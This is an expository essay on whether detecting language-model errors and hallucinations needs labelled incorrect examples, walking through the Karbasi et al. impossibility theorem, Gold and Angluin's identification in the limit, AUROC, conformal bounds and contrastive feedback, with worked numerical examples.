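# Whether Reliable Detection of Language-Model Errors Requires Expert-Labelled Feedback

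## Errors, detectors and kinds of feedback

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text such as answers, summaries and computer code. Some of its output is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones, so researchers build detectors, which are procedures that judge whether an output is wrong. Researchers disagree about what a detector has to learn from. Correct text and model outputs are both plentiful, but judgements that a particular output is wrong are harder to get, because they have to come from a person or tool more reliable than the model on the point in question.

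Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, work through a simple case. Someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answers that Haruki Murakami won it, for novels that explore alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse. Nothing in the wording gives the mistake away, since Murakami would be a plausible laureate and does write novels of that kind. A detector has to flag this answer without knowing who won. (If it held the list of laureates, nobody would need the model's answer in the first place.)

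In 2025 Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas studied error detection in an abstract setting where a "language" is the set of all correct statements. They proved that a detector which learns only from correct statements must fail for most collections of candidate languages, but one that also receives statements labelled as incorrect can succeed for every countable collection. They concluded that expert-labelled examples are essential for training detectors, and that the result lends theoretical support to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of tuning a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The short version of their conclusion, that reliable detection requires expert-labelled feedback, is ambiguous in nearly every word.

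### What counts as an error

An error is an output that is false or fails its task, such as a wrong date or a program that crashes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as a special case of error, the plausible falsehood. A garbled sentence may be an error, but it isn't a hallucination in this sense because it isn't plausible.

Whether a claim counts as false depends on the reference used to check it. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark the reply wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge might mark it right. Liu and colleagues propose naming the reference first, such as a source document or the official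 prize records, and then sorting each claim in the output as true, false or unknown against it. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one claim is false, but not if claims are merely unknown. The Murakami answer is therefore a hallucination, because its claim about the prize is false, even though its claim about the novels is true. This method does not settle every case. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones, a mistake that the question and answer alone do not reveal.

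Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident mistakes, meaning wrong answers that express no uncertainty. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but maybe Murakami" has been warned that the answer may be wrong. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the field should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters for detection because a detector can score well by flagging openly hedged answers, which any reader could have spotted.

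"Confabulation" is also ambiguous. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for arbitrary wrong answers, while Kim and colleagues use it for confident wrong answers that no rephrasing of the question corrects. A model that confidently keeps answering "Murakami" however the question is phrased is confabulating in the second sense but apparently not in the first.

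### Three tasks under one name

In the Nobel case, the task is to judge one output. The detector receives a question and an answer and returns either a verdict or a score for how suspect the answer looks. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method for this task that works even when humans might not know the answer.

The 2025 theorem concerns a different task, which is to judge whether a model produces any false output. The detector must decide whether G, the set of statements the model can produce, lies wholly inside K, the set of correct statements. A single false statement among a billion makes the answer no, and the detector need not identify that statement. Hardly anyone doubts that the answer is no for the models in use, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art systems. The theorem is therefore interesting much more for what it shows about the information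 a detector needs than for the verdict such a detector would give on a real model.

Then there is the task of estimating how often a model errs. Kalai and colleagues define the error rate as the probability that an output drawn from the model is an error:

err = Pr[x ∈ E], with x drawn from the model and E the set of errors.

How often a model errs can be measured in different ways. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a generator that makes finitely many errors from one that errs forever at a limited rate. For example, a model that errs at its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th outputs, and so on, never stops making errors, but the share of its outputs that are wrong shrinks towards zero. The paper also distinguishes the share of all outputs that are wrong from the share of distinct outputs that are wrong. If 990 out of 1,000 replies repeat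 the same true sentence and the other ten are ten different falsehoods, then 1% of all replies are wrong, but ten of the eleven distinct replies, or about 91%, are wrong.

A flawless judge of single outputs would help a great deal with the other two tasks. Anyone could run it on a random sample to estimate the error rate, or on one output after another until it found a falsehood, though a long search that found none would prove nothing. The reverse does not hold. Someone who knows that a model errs 3% of the time still doesn't know which answers to distrust, and a proof that no detector can certify a whole model as free of error would not rule out a detector that judges single answers well enough to be useful.

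### What a detector may receive

Suppose the Nobel question received two answers, that Murakami won (A) and that Fosse won (B). What a detector can work out about them depends on the information it gets.

| Information | In the Nobel case | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | "Jon Fosse won the 2023 prize" | B is right; A is wrong only if the prize had a single winner |
| Unlabelled outputs | A and B, with no marks on either | The answers conflict, so at least one is wrong if there was a single winner |
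| Negative example | A, marked "incorrect" | A is wrong; B remains open |
| Preference label | "B is better than A" | Which answer the rater favours; both could be wrong |
| Verifier result | A fails and B passes a check against the prize records | The status of both, provided the records are right |

Correct text supplies positive examples, which are statements known to be correct. The literature prize makes them seem more useful than they are, because it usually has one winner, so a true statement about who won rules out everyone else. Several people often share the physics prize, so knowing that one person won doesn't show whether another did, and a true statement missing from the text can't be distinguished from a false one.

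A detector can find some errors in unlabelled outputs if it has some knowledge of which answers exclude each other. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because a person has only one birthday, a detector could infer without labels that at least two of those dates were wrong. It could not have inferred that all three were wrong (the birthday is in autumn), and it would have found no conflict if the model had given 3 July every time.

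A negative example is a statement explicitly labelled as incorrect. Kalai and colleagues describe a learning problem they call Is-It-Valid, in which the learner receives many responses, each labelled as valid or as an error, and must classify new ones. How much a label helps with other cases depends on the subject. A learner may pick up something general about counting letters from labelled errors such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL". A birthday labelled as wrong is informative about only one person, because no pattern connects people's birthdays.

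An expert label is a judgement, made by a person competent in the subject, that something is correct or incorrect. The term describes who supplied the feedback, whereas "negative example" describes what the detector learns, though the two overlap heavily in practice. The theorem requires the labels to be correct, but they do not have to come from a human.

Preference labels record which of two outputs a rater thought was better, but both outputs could be correct or both false. For example, a rater could prefer one of two wrong answers, Murakami or Annie Ernaux, who won the year before. A rater who does not know the right answer may well choose the Murakami reply because it gives confident detail about his novels.

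A verifier is a mechanical check of correctness, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, among the evaluations that have one. A proposed change to the code counts as correct if it passes the unit tests. Several other evaluations on their list use a language model as the grader, which gives a judgment rather than a mechanical check and can mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Even a verifier checks only what it was built to check, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong in ways the tests don't cover.

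### What "reliable" can mean

The theorem's standard is correctness in the limit. The detector sees examples one at a time and may revise its verdict after each. It succeeds if, after some finite point, all its verdicts are correct. The definition sets no bound on when that point comes, and the detector is not told when it has passed it. The standard is strict in allowing no mistakes after that point, but very lax in allowing any finite number before it.

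Experiments on detectors commonly report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, suppose a detector gives two errors scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an error with a correct output, and the error scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore five out of six, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. To compute AUROC, somebody must already know which outputs are errors.

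A good AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector misses one of the two errors and flags one correct output. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches the other error without flagging any more correct outputs. AUROC also does not depend on how rare errors are. If each of the three correct outputs appeared a hundred times, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the threshold of 0.4 would flag 102 outputs, only two of them errors, and a person reviewing them would not find the detector reliable.

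Someone who must answer for the errors that slip through will want a guaranteed bound on them. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, seeks such a bound for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The detector must flag at least a share 1 − α of the hallucinated outputs, where α is the miss rate one is prepared to accept:

P(flag | error) ≥ 1 − α.

The method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from past cases. For α = 5%, the detector scores 99 outputs known to be wrong, and the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. The detector then flags any output that scores at or above it. If a new error is of the same kind as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the bottom five places fall below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, gives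 a more general rule that leads to the same threshold: one more than the number of misses among the n known cases, divided by n + 1, must be at most α. Here four of the known errors fall below the threshold, and (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.

"The same sort of thing" here means that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, so their joint probability is the same in any order. This condition can fail when the model or subject is new. The bound is also an average over cases, so a detector can satisfy it overall and still miss far more than 5% of the errors on some topic.

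The kind of example also matters. Like Sinha, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) sets its threshold from hallucinated outputs alone. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) starts from prompts that do not lead to hallucinations and bounds the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that the detector wrongly flags. Cases known to be sound can therefore be used to bound false alarms, while the first method needs known errors to bound missed errors. Neither bound is very useful alone. As Sinha warns, a detector that flags everything meets the bound on missed errors but provides no information.

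### What "requires" can mean

In its strong sense, "requires" means that no detector can reach the standard without labels. An impossibility proof can establish that, and a single detector that reaches the standard without labels refutes it. In the weak sense, "requires" means only that detectors do worse without labels. The dispute is then over how much worse they do, on which errors, and whether the improvement from labels is worth their cost.

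The theorem supports the strong sense when the task is to judge a whole model and the standard is being right in the limit. A finding that labels raise a detector's AUROC on single answers would support the weak sense. Someone who cites the theorem to show that a hospital cannot catch false answers without expert labels has changed both the task and the standard, and needs to justify each change.

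The conformal method needs known errors for another reason, which is that it uses them to set its threshold. That does not prove that every other method needs them too. For a 5% bound on the chance of missing an error, 19 known errors are enough. If the threshold is the lowest of their scores, a new error has one chance in 20 of scoring below it. With so few known errors, though, the threshold may be so low that the detector flags nearly everything.

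## Why correct examples alone may not reveal errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the strong claim that no detector can succeed without labelled errors. It describes a game in which an adversary shows a detector only correct statements. It proves that, for many collections of possibilities, every detector has some stream of correct statements on which it never stops making mistakes. The proof is short enough to follow in full, but the rules of the game come first because most of the doubt about the proof's relevance concerns them.

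### The detection game

The game is played over a countable set X of statements, meaning that they can be numbered x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on without leaving any out. The set of all finite texts in a given alphabet is one example. A "language" in this theory is any subset of X. Here it is easiest to think of each language as the set of statements that would be true in some possible world.

The detector has a countable list of candidate worlds, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the truth and lists its members one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats. Each member of K must appear at some finite step, and nothing false may appear. The language model is represented only by G, the set of statements it can produce.

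After each step t the detector returns a verdict, either "clean" (everything in G is true) or "errs" (something in G is false). It succeeds if there is some step t* after which every verdict is right:

for all t > t*, the verdict is "clean" exactly when G ⊆ K.

While running, the detector may use membership queries to check whether a statement x belongs to a candidate Lᵢ or to G. It may not check whether x belongs to K, because the answer would be a label. A collection of candidates allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every K in the collection, every G, and every order in which the adversary might list the statements in K.

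### A collection that defeats every detector

Let the number n stand for the statement "the program can process a file of n lines", where the program is some file-processing tool. If the program crashes on files longer than some limit of m lines, the set of true statements is {1, ..., m}. If it has no limit, the set is ℕ, all the natural numbers. The candidates for the set of true statements are therefore {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus ℕ. Suppose a language model generates the statement for every n, so G = ℕ. Its output is free of errors only if the program has no limit.

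The adversary first repeats 1 until the detector returns "errs". The detector has to do so eventually, because a stream of only 1s is a complete listing of {1}, and if the listed set is {1}, the claim about two-line files is false. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector returns "errs" again, then does the same with 3, and so on.

If the detector never returns "errs" while the adversary is repeating some number n, the stream stays at n forever and lists all of {1, ..., n}. The model then errs, but the detector keeps returning "clean". If the detector instead returns "errs" for every n, the stream lists all the natural numbers, so the model was right and the detector was wrong infinitely often. In both cases, there is no step t* after which the detector is always right.

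The adversary can legitimately choose K as it goes. The detector is a fixed procedure, so anyone who knew it could work out the whole stream beforehand, and the definition requires the detector to succeed on every stream.

The detector lacks a report of a crash. If it received a report that the program had failed on a file of 5,000 lines, it could return "errs" from then on and be right. Successful runs, however many there are, can't show whether the program has a limit, because they fit both a program with no limit and one whose limit is just above the longest file so far.

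### Identification and tell-tale sets

Mark Gold studied a closely related game in 1967. His learner also receives a complete stream of members of K, but after each one it has to name a candidate for K (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024, *Language Generation in the Limit*). It identifies K in the limit if, from some step on, it always names K.

A learner can discard a candidate that lacks some member of K as soon as that member appears in the stream. But as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, a learner that has guessed a proper superset of K will never see a counterexample, because every statement in the stream also belongs to its guess.

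In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can get round this. Each candidate Lᵢ needs a tell-tale set, which is a finite set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ such that

no candidate Lⱼ satisfies Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ.

In words, once the whole tell-tale has appeared, no smaller candidate inside Lᵢ can still account for the data. Angluin's theorem is that a collection is identifiable in the limit if and only if every candidate has a tell-tale. (A learner that is an actual program also needs some way to obtain the tell-tales, since, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out, their mere existence isn't sufficient.)

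The learner names the earliest candidate on the list that contains everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. This works because only finitely many candidates come before K first occurs on the list. Any of them that lacks a member of K is eliminated when that member appears. Any that is strictly larger than K stays consistent with the data, but its tell-tale can never appear in full, because K would then contain that tell-tale while lying strictly inside the candidate, which the definition rules out. K's own tell-tale is finite, so it eventually appears in full, and from some step on the learner names K.

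In the file example, {n} is a tell-tale for {1, ..., n}, because every candidate that contains n also contains all the smaller numbers. ℕ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers with largest member m fits inside {1, ..., m}, which is a smaller candidate. The collection is unidentifiable only because it includes ℕ. Without ℕ, the learner could name {1, ..., m}, where m is the largest number seen so far, and would always end up right.

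Detection is possible, by contrast, when the candidates are sets of multiples. For every positive whole number i, let Lᵢ be the set {i, 2i, 3i, ...}. Karbasi and colleagues use this collection as their Example 1. It illustrates the problem with large candidates, because L₁ contains every positive whole number and so no stream ever contradicts it. But it would be a mistake to cite the example as a case where detection is impossible. The smallest member of Lᵢ is i, so the smallest number in the stream eventually determines which candidate is true. In Angluin's terms, {i} is a tell-tale set, because any Lⱼ that contains i also contains every multiple of i. The collection is therefore identifiable, and by the theorem that follows, it allows detection too.

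### Why detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable collection allows detection from correct statements if and only if it is identifiable in the limit (Theorem 2.1). They do so by turning a procedure for either task into a procedure for the other.

Suppose first that someone has a learner that identifies K. At step t, the detector passes the newest statement to the learner and gets back a guess Lᵢ. It then checks x₁, ..., xₜ, the first t statements of X, and returns "errs" if any of them is in G but not in Lᵢ, and "clean" otherwise. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector is comparing G with the truth. If G ⊆ K, it will never find a discrepancy after that point. If G contains a false statement, the detector finds it once the learner has settled and t has reached that statement's position in the numbering of X.

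Suppose the correct outputs, K, are the multiples of 6, the model produces all multiples of 3, and the stream begins 18, 12, 6. The learner guesses the multiples of 18, then of 12, then of 6. At the third step, the detector checks the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and finds that the model can produce 3, which is not a multiple of 6. It returns "errs" and continues to do so, because no number smaller than 6 can appear in the stream. A different model could have triggered a false alarm along the way. If the model produced the multiples of 12 and the stream repeated 18 for long enough, the detector would have flagged 12, which is correct, and would have reversed its verdict only when a smaller number arrived.

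The harder half of the proof shows that a working detector can be used to identify K. The learner takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a statement already in the stream. It then runs a copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, treating that candidate as the output set G of a language model. It guesses the earliest candidate in which the detector finds no errors.

Consistency with the stream rules out candidates that lack part of K, and the detector rules out those strictly larger than K. Each larger candidate contains a false statement, so a working detector must return "errs" for it from some step on. K contains no false statements, so the detector eventually accepts it permanently. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, so the learner eventually rules them all out and names K from then on.

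In the file example, suppose that ℕ comes first in the list and K is {1, 2, 3}. Once 3 appears, it rules out {1} and {1, 2}. The data alone can never rule out ℕ, but a working detector run on ℕ would have to report that it contains false claims. The learner would then settle on {1, 2, 3}. But no learner can identify this collection, so no working detector for it exists.

The theorem therefore means that every negative result about identification also applies to detectors, and there are many. Regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, form an unidentifiable collection. So does any collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Karbasi and colleagues base their claim that detection is impossible for "most" collections on such results. "Most" is a judgement about the families that theorists usually study, since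 nobody has counted collections or assigned them probabilities. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) goes further and describes Gold's result as covering essentially any interesting collection that contains an infinite language. That seems too strong if taken literally, because the multiples are identifiable, and Angluin found another identifiable family, the pattern languages.

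### Why writing correctly can be easier than checking

If correct text can't reveal what is false, one might expect that a model trained on correct text couldn't learn to write correctly either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved otherwise. In their version of the game the algorithm has to produce, at each step, a statement that belongs to K and has not yet appeared. It succeeds if from some step on it always does so. They show that one algorithm manages this for every countable collection of infinite languages. (The languages have to be infinite, or the algorithm would run out of new things to write.)

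One example uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some candidates start at a number and go upwards forever, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and others run forever in both directions. This collection is not identifiable, because an adversary can keep extending the stream downwards and the learner can't tell whether the sequence has a lowest member that hasn't appeared yet. But once 3 and 7 have appeared, 11, 15, 19 and so on must all belong to the sequence, whichever candidate is right, so a generator can keep writing those numbers without making a mistake. This doesn't help a detector judge a model whose output set is all the whole numbers, because the correct verdict depends on whether the sequence has a lowest member.

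The general algorithm is more elaborate because in some collections no new statement follows from the data with certainty. At step t, it checks the first t candidates and keeps those that are consistent with the stream. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a consistent candidate critical if it is a subset of every consistent candidate earlier on the list. The algorithm outputs a new statement from the last critical candidate. After enough steps, K becomes critical and remains so, and any later critical candidate is a subset of K. The algorithm never identifies which candidate is K, but it doesn't need to, because every statement in the last critical candidate is then true.

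To produce only true statements, the algorithm may draw on ever smaller parts of K and leave most true statements out. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows that for some collections this loss of breadth is unavoidable, because no algorithm can both avoid false statements and cover the language exhaustively. A generator can avoid errors by choosing what to assert, but a detector must assess all of G, which someone else supplies.

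In this theory, a detector needs labelled errors, but learning to write only true things doesn't require them. Actual language models don't run this algorithm, and the result doesn't imply that they make no errors.

### Which simplifications favour the detector

The game leaves out much of what happens in practice, including prompts, mistakes in the training text and limits on time and computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make a negative result stronger, because a detector that fails under ideal conditions will hardly do better under worse ones.

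Several of the simplifications do seem to help the detector. The stream contains no falsehoods, unlike real text, which contains many. Every true statement in K also eventually appears. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) considers streams that list only part of K, and notes that identifying K is then no longer a meaningful goal. If the stream lists only statements that two candidates share, the detector can't use it to tell them apart. The detector can also consult every candidate world and has unlimited time. Removing any of these advantages can only make detection harder.

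Leaving out prompts doesn't obviously help or hurt either side. A question and its answer can count as a single statement, so "Who won the 2023 prize? Jon Fosse" belongs to K and the same question with "Haruki Murakami" does not. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their own result to a game in which the adversary supplies a prompt at each step. Prompts do change the task that people care about, which is usually to judge one answer to one question.

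The reply doesn't work for other features of the game, which favour the adversary. The detector has to handle any collection of candidates, the worst possible order of statements, and any set G, including the artificial models that the second half of the proof relies on. It also has to reach a verdict that a single false statement can overturn. A real detector might face easier conditions in each respect.

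Receiving the statements in random rather than worst-case order doesn't by itself make error detection possible, although further assumptions about how the data arise can. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of identification in which the statements are independent random draws from some distribution over K. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) reports an earlier result by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas that, in this setting, a learner can drive its chance of naming the wrong candidate to zero only for collections that were already identifiable against an adversary. The difficulty remains because the learner doesn't know the distribution. In the file example, files of more than a thousand lines could be so rare that the stream looks for a long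 time as if the program had a limit of a thousand. A random stream still lists all of K with probability one, so the proof's conversion of a detector into a learner works there too.

Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju also study a much easier goal, in which the learner names a candidate that covers as much of the data's probability as possible, with no penalty for including statements that never occur. They observe that a learner could meet this goal by always naming the set of all statements, if that set is a candidate. That may be fine for some purposes, but a detector that relied on such a guess would approve every falsehood.

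Allowing the learner several guesses at once, as the paper on list identification does, has a similar weakness. In the file example, the learner needs only two guesses, ℕ and {1, ..., m}, where m is the largest number seen so far. From some step on, one of them is right. But the model that outputs the claim that the program can handle any file is "clean" if ℕ is right and "errs" if {1, ..., m} is right, so the detector still can't tell which verdict is correct.

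### Whether real worlds are identifiable

The assumption about candidates matters much more. With a finite list of candidates, identification and detection are always possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. The learner guesses the even-length strings until it sees a string of odd length, and then switches. It will eventually be right, but no fixed number of examples guarantees this, because the adversary can hold back the odd-length strings for arbitrarily long.

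If statements have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and so only finitely many sets of them that could be the truth. Detection is then no longer impossible, but the detector may need nearly every true statement as an example first, which would make it useless to someone who needs an answer now.

Real questions may instead be like the one about the literature prize, which has a single right answer. Suppose every question has only one right answer, and there is only one way to write it. Then no candidate world can lie strictly inside another, because each contains exactly one answer to every question. Angluin's condition therefore holds, with the empty set as the tell-tale for every candidate, so detection needs no labelled errors.

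The difficulty returns with questions like the one about the physics prize, where the detector isn't told how many answers are right. Questions about a drug's side effects or the files a program can process also lead to candidates that nest inside one another. Even a date of birth can be phrased correctly in many ways. Presumably most long answers from a language model mix both kinds of claim, so the theorem is relevant to real cases but doesn't cover all of them.

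The same mathematics has been used to draw a different conclusion about how children learn to speak. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes an argument that children get no information about which sentences are wrong, yet don't end up with a language that is too large. Its proponents conclude that some innate ability, specific to language, must keep children away from the larger languages. Many cognitive scientists have treated Gold's theorem as the precise form of this argument, although views differ about what the theorem shows. Whether or not the ability is innate, the argument infers from success without labels that the candidates are restricted. If detectors turned out to work well without labelled errors, we could use Theorem 2.1 to infer the same about their candidates.

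### One statement, or a tolerable rate of error

A language model sampled without any cut-off gives every possible string at least a tiny probability. Under a strict reading, G, the set of strings the model can produce, then contains every falsehood, so we know the model errs without needing a detector. A practical detector would have to judge either a single statement or how often the model errs, and the impossibility result is weaker in both cases.

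Under the same rules, a detector can eventually judge any single statement x correctly. It returns "wrong" until x appears in the stream and "right" from then on. If x is true, it appears at some finite step, and the detector is correct from that step on. If x is false, it never appears, so the detector is correct from the start. This method works for every countable collection, identifiable or not, and extends to any finite set of outputs. The theorem therefore depends on the detector having to judge infinitely many statements at once, with no step by which all of them have appeared.

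Nobody would want to use such a detector, because it flags every statement that isn't yet in the text it has been given, including the true ones. It meets the standard of being right in the limit, but its answer about a new statement shows only whether the statement is in that text.

Something similar happens with a tolerable rate of error. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces statement x, and suppose the detector can look this up. At any step t, the model's error rate is at most the probability of everything that the stream has not yet confirmed:

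err ≤ 1 − (sum of p(x) over the distinct statements seen by step t).

Suppose a model produces only four statements, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the last of them is false. Once the first two have appeared in the stream, the error rate can be at most 20%. After the third it can be at most 5%, which is the true rate, and the bound stays there. In general, the bound falls towards the true rate as the stream continues, for any collection of candidates. A detector could therefore decide whether a model errs more than, for example, 10% of the time, and be right in the limit unless the true rate is exactly 10%. The method fails when the tolerance is zero, as in Theorem 2.1, because the bound never reaches zero for a model with infinitely many true outputs.

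Karbasi and colleagues suggest relaxing the task, and leave open whether a detector could tell if the density of errors exceeds some threshold. The answer depends largely on how density is measured. If each distinct statement counts equally, the file example is as hard as before. When the program has any limit, the model is right about finitely many file lengths and wrong about all the rest, so the share of its claims that are wrong tends to 100%. When there is no limit, the share is zero. The adversary can therefore use the same stream to defeat a detector whether its threshold is 10% or 90%. Weighting statements by how often the model produces them changes the problem, since very long files may rarely come up.

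Even then, how tight the bound is depends on how much of the model's output also appears in the trusted text. The bound might become small fairly soon if the model answers a fixed list of common questions in a few set phrases. But when a model composes new sentences, hardly any of its output will appear word for word in a trusted text, so the bound will stay close to 100% even if nearly everything the model writes is true.

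## What labelled errors change, and what weaker signals can do

Correct text can confirm that a statement is true, but it never marks one as false. Karbasi and colleagues therefore study a second version of the detection game, in which the adversary lists every statement in X, in any order, and correctly labels each one "true" or "false". By their Theorem 2.3, a detector given these labelled statements can succeed for every countable collection of candidates.

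At each step, the detector in the proof checks whether G, the set of statements the model can produce, contains any statement that has already appeared with the label "false". If so, it returns "errs", and otherwise it returns "clean". If everything in G is true, no statement labelled false can belong to G, so the detector correctly returns "clean" at every step. If G contains a falsehood, that falsehood must appear in the stream at some finite step, and the detector returns "errs" from then on.

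In the earlier file-processing example, n stands for the claim that the program can process a file of n lines. Suppose the real limit is five lines, so K = {1, ..., 5}. Here are the detector's verdicts on three models as the first four labels arrive.

| Step | Statement and label | Model claims every n | Model claims 1, 2, 3 | Model claims 1, 2, 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, true | clean | clean | clean |
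| 2 | 6, false | errs | clean | clean |
| 3 | 1, true | errs | clean | clean |
| 4 | 900, false | errs | clean | errs |

The first model is the one that defeated every detector when the stream held only true statements. Now a single label settles the matter.

### What the rule uses and what it ignores

The third model shows how little this detector learns from its labels. In every candidate world, a program that fails on six lines also fails on 900, so the label at step 2 already proves that the third model errs. The detector misses this because it only looks up statements and never uses the list of candidates. The proof would hold even if K were not on that list.

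A detector can also generalise. Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can identify every countable collection from a fully labelled stream. The learner guesses the earliest candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate disagrees with K about some statement, and that statement's label eventually rules the candidate out. The detector can then compare the model's output with the learner's guess, as in the proof of Theorem 2.1. This detector could reject the claim about 900 lines before its label arrived but, unlike the look-up rule, it can raise false alarms. After step 2 the learner would guess {1, 2, 3}, so the detector might flag a correct claim about four lines and withdraw the flag later.

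The look-up rule also ignores every "true" label and every label on a statement the model can't produce, so a list of the model's own falsehoods would work equally well. Only false statements matter here because the question is whether G contains any, and one is enough to answer it. If the question were whether the model leaves out anything true, correct text alone would be enough, because the detector could report an omission as soon as it saw a true statement that the model can't produce.

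This detector's alarms are final, but it can never confirm that a model is clean. At step 3, for example, the second and third models have identical records, but only one is free of errors. The adversary could have withheld the label for 900 for a million steps, so the theorem doesn't bound how long detection takes or how many labels it uses.

The proof also doesn't depend on who supplies the labels, so a proof checker that is never wrong would suffice. Karbasi and colleagues use the word "expert" only when they interpret the theorem. They are presumably thinking of the many subjects that have no such mechanical source of labels. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about the supply of labels, which the theorem is not about.

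### From sufficient to necessary

Karbasi and colleagues write in their introduction that expert feedback, particularly negative examples, is "critical and fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. Their two theorems show that correct examples alone often fail and that full labels always suffice, but not that nothing else could replace negative examples, which the claim of necessity also requires. Karbasi and colleagues seem aware of this gap, because their conclusion lists other forms of feedback as a direction for future work.

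In the file example, one extra bit of information can replace the labelled errors. Suppose someone who knows the program tells the detector only whether the program has a limit. If it has none, the true set is ℕ. If it has one, the largest number seen so far in the stream eventually equals the limit. Either way, the detector is eventually right.

*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes the general form of this trick. Some collections that are not identifiable can be split into a few parts that are each identifiable. If every example carries a colour that shows which part K belongs to, the learner can identify K. The file collection needs two colours, one for the worlds with a limit and one for the world without a limit.

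Such results about identification carry over to detection, because the detector in the first half of the proof of Theorem 2.1 needs only a learner's guess, however the learner reached it. Any extra signal that lets a learner identify K therefore also lets a detector succeed, as long as the detector can still check which statements belong to a candidate and which the model can produce.

The claim that labels are necessary is still partly right. Correct text alone is not enough because it can't rule out candidates that are strictly larger than K, and rejecting such a candidate means concluding that it contains something false. Any substitute for labels must therefore carry some information about falsehood, though it need not identify a false statement. For example, "The program has a limit" implies that some claims about file length are false, without identifying any of them.

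### Pairs that differ in truth

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a signal that includes false statements but doesn't mark them. Each item in the stream is a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, and the learner is not told which. Every true statement has to appear in some pair. (Two contradictory answers from a model give weaker information, since both may be false, and a human preference gives a direction but no guarantee about truth.)

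Feedback that pairs a true statement with a false one, without showing which is which, can make errors impossible to detect. Suppose the true statements are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in one world, and b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on in the other, with no overlap. One statement known to be true would show which world is real, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, {a₃, b₃} and so on are valid in both. Li and colleagues use this example to show that no learner can identify the truth from such pairs. Detection fails too, because a model that produces exactly the a-statements makes no errors in the first world and only errors in the second, yet the detector receives the same stream in both.

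Pairs do better in the file example only because every statement in it could be true. Any pair contains a false claim about file length, so the first pair proves that the program has a limit, and a model that claims the program can process files of every length n is wrong. If we add a statement that is false in every world, such as "the program can process a file of minus one lines", the adversary can pair each true statement with that one. The pairs then carry no more information than a list of true statements, and the strategy that defeated the detector before defeats it again.

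Li and colleagues prove that this is typical. Among candidates that make at least one statement true and at least one false, correct pairs allow identification for strictly fewer collections than positive examples do. The candidates still need tell-tale sets. In addition, if neither of two candidates contains the other, they must share at least one true statement and together cover all of X, so that no statement is false in both. If one of them is the real world and a statement true in both appears in a pair, its partner must be false in the real world and therefore true in the other candidate. That candidate makes both statements true, so the pair rules it out.

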